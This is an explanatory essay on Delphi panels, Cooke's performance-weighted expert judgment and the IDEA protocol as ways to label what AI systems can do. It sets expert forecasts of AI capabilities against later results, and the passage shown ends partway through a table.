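In the Delphi method, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts answer separately and don't know who said what. Suppose one member of a panel on tax preparation has watched current AI systems fail to ask clients the right questions. The others can learn this between rounds and correct their labels. They could not do so if the organisers averaged a single round of answers.

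### How a panel works

The method comes from RAND, a think tank in California. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, traces its main idea, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, to a paper he wrote with Olaf Helmer in 1953. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, describes a typical panel of 15 to 35 people and a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, for example by giving the year in which an event will happen.
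2. The organisers report the range of answers and ask anyone at either extreme to reconsider or give reasons.
3. The organisers summarise the reasons without names. Everyone sees them beside the group's new answer, may rebut them, and answers again.
4. After one more exchange of arguments, the experts give their final answers. The organisers usually take the median as the group's answer.

Some organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, and others continue until the experts agree. In the second case, agreement is weak evidence, because the organisers would have held more rounds without it.

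Dalkey designed the procedure to avoid three faults of ordinary meetings. The person who talks most has the most influence, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Anonymity reduces this influence. Much of the talk serves the interests of individuals or the group instead of the problem, and controlled feedback reduces such talk. People also feel pressure to conform. Taking a median reduces that pressure because nobody has to agree with the group at the end.

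### When revision helps

Even without those pressures, revision can make the group's answer worse. It improves the answer only if the less accurate members do most of the moving, and in the right direction. The median alone doesn't help them much with this. If an expert first answers x and the median is M, the expert may move some fraction k of the way towards it:

new answer = x + k(M − x)

If every k is between 0 and 1, nobody crosses the median. In a panel with an odd number of members, the median therefore stays the same, however closely the answers bunch together.

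Suppose five experts estimate what percentage of a tax preparer's hours a current AI system could save. One of them, who has timed such a system on real returns, says 80%. A later trial shows that the correct figure is 75%.

| After the first round | Answers | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has moved yet | 10, 20, 40, 50, 80 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 25, 30, 40, 45, 60 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
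| Only the expert who said 80 moves, to 45 | 10, 20, 40, 45, 50 | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| The other four accept her reasons and move halfway to 80 | 45, 50, 60, 65, 80 | 35 | 60 | 60 |

When everyone moves towards the median, the range halves to 35 points, but the group's answer is still 35 points too low. The experts' average error falls slightly, from 37 to 35 points, so an organiser could report that the experts had improved even though the group's answer had not. When four experts accept the fifth's reasons, the range also shrinks to 35 points, but the group's error falls to 15. The narrowing of the range alone therefore cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

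In Dalkey's experiments, how far people changed their answers depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the median. Delphi relies on people further from the truth moving more. They probably did, since the groups' medians improved more often than not.

### Experiments with checkable answers

Dalkey's subjects were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, who answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five each answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half through four rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire median was more accurate than the discussion group's consensus on 13 of the 20 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

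In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers, and answered again. The median became more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four, and it stayed the same on the other eight. The same people then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, which improved the median on nine questions and worsened it on eight. Across Dalkey's experiments, the spread of answers narrowed much more than accuracy improved.

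*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) is the main review of such experiments. Delphi was more accurate than simply pooling individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, also with 2 ties. If Delphi had no real advantage and the studies were independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22 percent of the time. The evidence that Delphi is more accurate is therefore fairly good for the comparison with simple pooling, but weaker for the comparison with discussion groups.

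These counts don't show how large the gains were, and researchers may have been more willing to publish successes. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, such as having people give private estimates before and after a guided discussion. In a commentary on the review, Armstrong (1999) adds that few studies have tested Delphi's accuracy and that many of them leave out the conditions, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the procedure matter.

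Sharing the reasons behind forecasts may be one of the parts of the Delphi method that improves accuracy. In a 1996 experiment by the same two reviewers, people who received reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more often improvements. This makes sense, because an expert who sees only a median learns that others disagree but has no help in judging who is right, which reasons can provide.

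Dalkey's data also suggest that organisers should publish the spread of the first-round answers. On average, the group's error was larger on questions where people had disagreed more at the start, although the correlation across individual questions was only 0.26. The final spread partly measures how willing the experts were to change their answers after seeing one another's. Even in the first round, the errors were larger than random scatter would produce, which suggests that the students shared some mistakes.

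### Sackman's attack and the replies

RAND also published the harshest criticism of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 studies and concluded that governments and companies should stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. He objected that the questions were so vague that each expert could picture a different event, and that experts gave snap answers. As a panellist in a Canadian study, he timed himself answering 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the organiser that he had no confidence in the results.

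Sackman also thought that Delphi manufactures consensus. Anyone who holds out forces the whole panel into another tedious round, so even stubborn members may give in. To show how easily a number can produce agreement, he cited a 1938 study by Douglas McGregor. McGregor asked people to predict the following year's membership of the American Communist Party, which was then about 35,000. With no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. After the same people saw past figures that McGregor had secretly multiplied by five, the middle half ran from 160,000 to 180,000, roughly five times the party's actual size.

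McGregor's subjects could reasonably trust the feedback they received, which looked like official statistics, whereas a panel's median deserves less trust. The study still shows that feedback alone can produce close agreement. Even an accurately reported median could have the same effect if it were based on a shared error.

Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and in 1975 a forecasting journal devoted an issue to responses. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) had already conceded many of the same weaknesses, including ambiguous questions and uneven expertise, but argued that these apply even more strongly to less systematic uses of expert judgment. Gordon later conceded more, writing that a panel's results represent only that panel's opinions and would not predict another panel's, and that the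 method's value lies in the ideas and arguments it brings out.

The experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed answer part of Sackman's criticism, because they compared Delphi with alternatives on questions with known answers. But his complaint about vague questions applies fully to feasibility labels, because panel members could agree on a label while having different tasks in mind. Gordon's defence doesn't help here, because anyone who uses a panel's labels as ground truth needs them to be accurate, even if the arguments behind them are interesting.

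### What became of old forecasts

In the first published Delphi study, in 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked six panels about the next 50 years. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Over four questionnaires, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the answers typically shrank to five eighths of its original width, but only to 73 percent for the automation panel. Gordon and Helmer warn that feedback may not have caused all of the narrowing, because they reworded some questions and the panels' membership changed.

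One of the automation panel's 25 items closely resembles a modern feasibility question. Panelists estimated when a machine would be able to answer the printed questions of a standard IQ test, possibly with diagrams, and score above 150. In the third round, the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, after the wording was clarified, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. General-purpose models that could even attempt such a test, diagrams included, arrived only in the 2020s, so the fourth-round answers were less accurate than the third-round answers even though they were closer together.

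The same panel forecast that the automation of office work and services would displace a quarter of the workforce. The forecast appears in a list ordered by date, and its position implies a median date between 1974 and 1979. No displacement on that scale happened in the 1970s.

Retrospective reviews can make such forecasts look better than they were by counting events that happened much later than predicted as successes. Gordon lists automated translation among the forecasts that were "on target", and *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) also counts it as a success. But the panels had expected it in the 1970s, and software that translates with reliably correct grammar took decades longer.

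Other panels made similar mistakes about automation. In a 1970s manufacturing study quoted in Baudin's *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (2020), experts reached "good consensus" on 94 forecasts, including one that complete factories would have full on-line automation by 1985. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), a follow-up with the contributors to a 1969 Delphi, reports that the forecasts had been too optimistic and that many contributors had become disillusioned with the project. Sackman would have discounted even this check, because it compares people's opinions with their own later opinions.

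The 1964 population panel erred in the other direction. It expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but Bauman notes that there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. A few old studies, some of them remembered because they were wrong, can't provide an error rate for Delphi, but they show that experts who largely agreed about automation could be wrong by decades.

### The OECD's missing revisions

The OECD had more practical reasons for using Delphi in its studies of AI capabilities. Its 2016 meeting had been expensive and had left the experts little time to think alone. The OECD then chose a modified version of the method, for reasons explained by Baret, Révai and colleagues, who include Gene Rowe of the 1999 review and Fergus Bolger, another specialist in expert judgment. The experts came from different branches of computer science, and none could know every relevant system. A specialist in language,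 for example, might need to learn about recent progress in vision from a colleague. The OECD also wanted the experts to agree, on the reasonable ground that what current AI can do "should be knowable".

The OECD's experts discussed a summary of their ratings in an online meeting and could then revise them. Members of a classical Delphi panel never meet, which helps keep dominant speakers from swaying the group. The OECD gave up some of that protection so that its experts could exchange more information.

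During the meeting, the experts said many times how they would change a rating now that they understood the task better, but none of them went back to the survey to do it. The OECD dropped the option to revise ratings from later studies. Baret and colleagues suggest that the experts may have felt they had already corrected themselves by speaking. The adult test was also long, and it was hard to ask busy people to do more than one survey and one meeting.

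Without revision, the process is a one-round survey followed by a discussion. The OECD's published percentages come from the survey, so they simply pool the experts' answers, a method that Delphi beat in 12 of the 16 studies in Rowe and Wright's review. Delphi's record in those studies is therefore no reason to trust the OECD's numbers.

The discussion was still useful because it brought out the different interpretations behind the numeracy ratings. Baret and colleagues report that the experts broadly agreed in most cases once the OECD took their comments into account. But that agreement came from an open meeting, where some experts may have kept their doubts to themselves, and it doesn't provide a corrected label for each question.

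Payment might have brought some experts back for a second round. When the OECD recruited new experts for its school science study, more than half of those offered 800 euros completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. But each group had just 11 people, and the survey had one round.

It would have been easier to ask the experts, before they left the meeting, to rate again only the questions on which somebody had changed their mind. The OECD could also have used what Gordon calls a real-time Delphi, in which panellists see the group's average and reasons online and can change an answer whenever they like, without a second questionnaire. Revised ratings on the 16 science questions for which the OECD had GPT-3.5's answers would also have given some indication of whether discussion made the experts more accurate or only brought their ratings closer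 together.

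## Cooke's classical model of weighting experts

Delphi panels usually give every expert's final answer the same weight, so an expert who is right still has to persuade the others. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method that tests the experts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The experts also answer the questions whose answers nobody can check, and those who do better on the seed questions get more weight on these. Cooke called this the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing.

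### From seed questions to a weight

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the method in full. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. Suppose the question is how many of 100 fictional tax returns an AI system will complete without an error. An expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 is 90 percent sure that the result will lie between 20 and 80.

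The three numbers divide the possible results into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Once the organisers have the true answers to N seed questions, they calculate the share that fell into each bin, s, and measure how far s is from p:

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p)

I(s, p) is 0 when the shares match exactly. If the seeds are independent and the expert's probabilities are right, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the chance that an expert whose probabilities are right would do at least this badly.

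Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. For expert A, the true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the bins, exactly as they should, so I is 0 and the accuracy score is 1. For expert B, they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5. Half of the true answers are outside B's 90 percent intervals, when only two should be. The calculation for B is

I = 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511

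2 × 20 × 0.511 = 20.4

which gives a p-value of about 0.00014.

Experts who know very little can still score well on accuracy if they give wide intervals. The second score therefore measures information, or how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a background distribution. The usual background is an even spread over a range that covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, plus a margin of typically 10 percent at each end. If r is the share of that range in each bin, the information for one question is

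Σ p ln(p/r)

and the expert's score is the average over the seeds. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the range is always 0 to 100, that A answers 20, 50 and 80 every time, and that B answers 40, 50 and 60. The same 20 true answers can produce both experts' results.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the range in each bin | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Information | 0.226 | 1.146 |
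| Statistical accuracy | 1 | 0.00014 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.226 | 0.00016 |
| Share of the weight | 99.93% | 0.07% |

B's answers are five times as informative as A's, but this hardly matters, because accuracy scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands. Informativeness mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally accurate.

The last step is to set a cutoff and give no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below it. Any cutoff above 0.00014 would remove B. The organisers try different cutoffs, score each resulting weighted average on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff with the best score. The cutoff is also part of Cooke's proof that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe.

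In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review, this procedure gave all the weight to one expert. Cooke and Goossens tell clients who are uneasy about this that experts with no weight still have value, because the panel could lose its best member and still produce an answer.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights had a better combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels. But the organisers had chosen the weights to do well on the same seed questions they used for the comparison. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the comparison used the same formula that was used to set the weights, which may have favoured performance weights.

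The best test of performance weights would use the questions the panel was convened to answer, but their true answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would occur about 21 percent of the time.

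Cooke objects that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and gives a simple example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average forecast is 50 percent. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted forecast gives tails only a 32 percent chance. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always gives too low a chance to the result it is tested on. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about 90 times worse than it should. The objection seems sound, and a milder form of the bias probably remains whenever researchers divide one set of seeds in two.

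Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the seeds of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, applied the same code to 33 newer studies. They recommended judging the method by the splits that use 80 percent of the seeds to set the weights.

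| Test | Comparisons | Performance weights better |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens, same seeds for weights and test | 45 | 44 (98%) |
| Clemen, one seed left out at a time | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Cooke, half the seeds predicting the other half | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every split | 62 | 45 (73%) |
| Colson and Cooke, 80 percent of seeds predicting the rest | 33 | 26 (79%) |

Performance weights therefore outperform equal weights on new questions about three times in four. The size of the advantage is less settled. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013), their combined score in the 62 studies is on average 2.46 times that of equal weights. Colson and Cooke give 2.25 for the same studies. In their own 33 studies, the ratio fell from 3.36 on the original seeds to 1.44 on new questions, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared.

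The remaining advantage of performance weighting comes entirely from its more informative distributions. They were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones in Colson and Cooke's test, but their accuracy score was only about three quarters as high. Performance weighting still had the higher combined score, but someone who mainly wants a 90 percent interval to contain the truth 90 percent of the time might reasonably prefer equal weights.

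Equal weights scored higher than performance weights in seven of the 33 studies. Performance weights did worst by comparison in a study labelled San Diego, where their combined score was 0.44 times that of equal weights. Performance weights did best in panels with at least one very accurate expert. The numbers of experts and seeds made no clear difference within the range these panels used.

Some researchers have found no advantage. Lin and Cheng tested the model by leaving out one seed at a time. In 2008 they reported a significant benefit across 28 studies, but a year later they found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies. Cooke took part in most of the favourable tests, though not in Eggstaff and colleagues'.

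These tests compare whole distributions, while a feasibility label is usually a single answer. The evidence on single answers usually favours performance weights too. In the tests by Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74 percent of the time. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that medians from performance-weighted distributions improved point forecasts by 43 percent and medians from equally weighted ones by 29 percent, so most of that gain did not require performance weights. In a study of Dutch office rents, the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the actual rents than the performance-weighted ones, even though equal weights had a much lower accuracy score (0.06, compared with 0.33).

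### How many seeds are enough

With few seeds, an overconfident expert can outscore a well-calibrated one by chance. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. This expert has a 24 percent chance of a higher accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated one on five seeds, and a 14 percent chance on ten. Even with 23 seeds, the weights can be unstable. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, removing a single seed could change one expert's weight from 77 percent to as little as 41 percent or as much as 100.

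Adding seeds helps less if their answers depend on a common cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts who answered 100 closely related seeds. The usual test should give 5 percent of such experts a score below 0.05, but it gave 68 percent of them a score that low. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

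This would be a serious problem for seeds about AI. If the organisers ran all 20 seed tasks on one new model and it did better than anyone expected, every expert would have underestimated it on most of the tasks. The score would count that one mistake many times. Calleo's simplest correction replaces N with the effective number of seeds. If expert B's 20 seeds counted as 12, the test statistic would fall from 20.4 to 12.3, and the accuracy score would rise from 0.00014 to about 0.0065. B would still do badly, but the evidence would be much less extreme.

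Under Calleo's model, any number of seeds is worth at most about 15 independent ones if the results of every pair have a correlation of at least 0.25 that the expert cannot explain. An organiser with a limited budget would therefore do better to test several AI systems on varied tasks than to run hundreds of similar tasks on one.

### Scoring yes-or-no labels

No published study appears to have used the classical model to weight feasibility labels. The standard version cannot score a plain yes or no, because the label does not show how sure the rater is. Organisers could ask how many of 100 tax returns a named system would get right, or what percentage of a preparer's time it would save, instead of asking whether AI can prepare a tax return. Raters could then give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles as usual, and the answers would also provide some information about how reliable the AI is.

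If the organisers need yes-or-no labels, they can ask for the probability that the AI will succeed. The classical model has a version for such answers, in which experts sort events into groups with stated chances of 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. None of the 45 panels used it, and it would take many tasks to check every group. A simpler choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

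Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the AI succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an AI system attempts ten seed tasks and succeeds on six. Rater C gave 80 percent to six tasks, five of which the AI completed, and 30 percent to the other four, of which it completed one. C's score is

(5 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 1 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.16

Rater D agreed with Rater C about which tasks were feasible but gave those tasks 100 percent and the others 0. Rater E gave every task 60 percent.

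| Rater | Correct if 50% or more means yes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| D | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
| E | 6 of 10 | 0.24 |

C and D would have given identical yes-or-no labels, but C scores better because C was less sure of the two that were wrong. There is no single correct way to turn these scores into weights. One option is to weight experts in proportion to their improvement over E, who did not distinguish between tasks. C improves on E by 0.08 and D by 0.04, so C gets two thirds of the weight, D gets one third and E gets none.

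Ten tasks are too few to make these weights reliable. If the AI had also completed the one task that C wrongly rated at 80 percent, C and D would both have scored 0.10.

Cooke advises against adding up scores of this kind. In his example, two forecasters each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days. The first is well calibrated, so it rains on 15 percent of the days given a 15 percent chance, for example. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50 percent and always rains on days given more. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, yet they get a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.08 compared with 0.17 for the first.

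This is a good objection if someone needs the probabilities themselves, for instance to calculate the risk that a dam fails. It matters less for feasibility labels. Someone who read every probability above 50 percent as a yes would be right every day with the second forecaster and often wrong with the first. For a ministry that needs to know which tasks AI can do, the more useful rater gets the better Brier score.

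### Where seed tasks could come from

Organisers can make seeds for feasibility labels by running current AI systems on a sample of the tasks. They would have to write out each task with its input files and a pass mark, choose the system and its settings, and run it several times. The raters would see the same details but not the results. Published benchmark results would make poor seeds because some raters will remember them. Workers judged AI output on thousands of O\*NET tasks for Mertens and colleagues, and that output could supply seeds at little extra cost if the raters had not seen the results.

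The seeds have to test the same knowledge as the real questions. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field. Even seeds from the right field can test the wrong knowledge. For the seeds in a study of space debris, experts had to estimate how many tracked particles entered orbit in particular years. They did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied almost at random.

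Seeds for feasibility labels would have a similar weakness, because the easiest tasks to test have digital inputs and clear answers. A rater who correctly judges how well AI calculates tax may be much worse at judging how well it interviews a nervous client. The organisers could include a few expensive seeds, such as simulated interviews, to check whether the same raters do well on both kinds of task.

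Skill may not carry over to future systems either. A rater can do well on today's seeds by knowing how one model behaves, and that knowledge may be useless in two years. Seeds based on current systems also do not test how well a rater judges the pace of progress. Cooke and Goossens leave open how far differences between experts persist beyond the seeds. Organisers who want forecasts could ask raters about models due within six months and score the answers after release. This would test some of the skill needed for forecasting, though only over a short period.

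Like plain averaging, weighting cannot remove an error that all the raters share. But seed questions can reveal such an error even when the raters agree. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts did badly on the 31 seed questions, and the performance-weighted answer had an accuracy score of only 0.0001.

The OECD considered the classical model for its own studies before it chose a modified Delphi. Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that testing experts may alienate them. Cooke and Goossens, however, report that their experts "overwhelmingly" supported being measured. They concede that the method is expensive, since most studies take one to three months of one person's work. That seems affordable for an index that governments use to plan retraining, although running the AI systems and grading their output would add to the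 cost.

### The IDEA protocol and AI risk

The IDEA protocol combines seed questions with the discussion of a Delphi panel. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the questions and answer alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to make sure everyone understands the questions the same way. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, with no need to agree. In the version Baret and colleagues describe, the experts also answer seed questions at the start, and the organisers use the results to weight the final estimates.

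This approach would have suited the OECD's numeracy study, where experts disagreed largely because they had different tasks in mind. Discussion could have settled what the question meant, and seed questions could then have helped show whose answers deserved more weight.

Researchers have begun to use the protocol to estimate risks from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a two-round study with nine cybersecurity experts. For each quantity, each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it is demanding, and one model of a ransomware attack required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

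In an earlier pilot without seed questions, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25 percent, and then described the hardest hacking challenge the AI could solve. The experts discussed their estimates in two separate groups.

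For the fourth of five challenges, the study reports estimates from five experts. Before the discussion, the three in the first group averaged 52 percent and the two in the second averaged 34. Afterwards, the averages were 58 and 33. Estimates within each group had converged, but the gap between the groups had grown from 18 to 25 points. The first group thought an AI able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought the challenges were too tidy to be much evidence about real attacks.

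Murray and colleagues averaged all the estimates equally, which gives 48 percent for this challenge, a figure none of the five had chosen. Seed questions could have helped show which group's reasoning was better, but they are hard to create for crimes, since nobody should commit one as a test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists calibration against ground truth as an unresolved problem.

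The closest use of Cooke's idea in AI so far treats language models as the experts. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used a fifth of the questions in each exam subject as seed questions and weighted each model by the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. In a mixed panel of seven models, this raised accuracy on one set of exams from 92.1 percent with equal weights to 94.3 percent. In a panel of three similarly strong models, accuracy barely changed, from 93.9 to 94.0 percent. If the same holds for people, seed questions would be most useful for panels that mix AI researchers, workers and crowd workers, whose knowledge of AI and of the job differs most.

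## How expert judgments compare with what AI systems did

Seed questions test raters before anyone relies on their labels. Researchers can also check older judgments against what happened, because AI systems have since done many things that experts expected to take decades. Experts have often expected AI to pass hard tests later than it did, but in the best-known trial of AI on real work, they expected it to help much more than it did.

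### Forecasts of single tasks

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of several dozen tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. A task counts as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot observe what a lab could build, so Levermore (2023) used a stricter test to score the 2016 survey. He counted a task only if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He compared these results with the experts' estimates of how likely each task was to be feasible after five and a half years.

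By his count, AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and the experts' median forecasts implied about nine. The table groups the milestones by their probability in those forecasts.

| Forecast chance | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 to 49% | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 50 to 89% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The groups are small, but AI systems more often succeeded at the tasks that experts had rated more likely. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been worse if every forecast date had been 1.5 times more distant (about 0.27) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29). Levermore concludes that the experts judged the overall pace of progress fairly well.

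They were less good at picking which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same chance, 10 in 32, would have scored

(10/32) × (22/32) = 0.21

which is no worse. This comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knew that share in 2016. Levermore also rounded the forecasts down, so a task with a 10 percent chance after three years and a 50 percent chance after ten counted as 10 percent. The experts did know something about the order, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random.

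AI progressed faster than the experts expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The median expert gave AI an even chance by 2026 of writing simple Python programs and of transcribing noisy speech as well as people do. Levermore judged that AI had met both milestones by early 2023. The experts also gave it an even chance of beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and of folding laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022. Levermore judged that AI had not yet done either.

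The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the median expert gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, within 35 years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90.

The 2023 survey asked about an even harder milestone, solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2050. Three years after the survey, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

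This proof does not strictly meet the milestone, because the survey required a solution "without more input from humans", as Grace and colleagues record. The headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) gives AI the credit, but according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even so, the forecast of 2050 now looks much too late.

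In later surveys, experts did not correct the earlier caution about single tasks. Grace and colleagues could compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later while only 3 had moved earlier. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that ChatGPT met several milestones within months of the 2022 survey, which had put them about five years away.

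The survey's method may explain a little of this. The organisers asked how many years remained until a task became feasible, then fitted a curve to each person's answers that covers only the future. Even if every respondent thought AI could already do a task, the combined forecast would still be a date slightly after the survey.

### Tournaments and a continuing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the participants' forecasts on four questions about AI. Three were about the best scores on existing benchmarks, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

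Both the AI experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but the AI experts' forecasts were closer. On average, the AI experts had given the actual outcomes a 25 percent chance, and the superforecasters had given them 10 percent. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the AI experts had forecast an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

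Participants in the same tournament also forecast when advanced AI would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* reports median dates of 2046 from the AI experts and 2060 from the superforecasters. The results so far only slightly favour the experts' earlier date. Just nine AI experts gave a date, and the four scored questions all depended on how fast language models improved, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

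A biology study found a more worrying error. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Testing then showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it. The experts knew virology well but misjudged what AI could do within months of the survey.

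The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a continuing panel. In spring 2026 it asked the panel to forecast a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the longest software task a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

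The experts' forecast implied that the figure would double about every seven months:

8.4 months / log₂(3.4/1.5) = 7.1 months

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This does not show that the figure doubles every 18 days, because a single release can make progress look sudden. But the experts' forecast could be right only if AI improved very little in the remaining seven months, and progress did not slow that much.

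In most of these misses, the experts underestimated AI, as the OECD experts did in their 2016 forecast for the hardest numeracy questions. One likely reason is that developers work hard to improve scores on well-known tests with clear answers. The same experts might be more accurate, or might overestimate AI, on ordinary work that nobody has turned into a test.

### A measured change in working time

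METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to what raters judge under the 2023 rubric, which is how much AI changes the time a task takes. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When allowed to use AI, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

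| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
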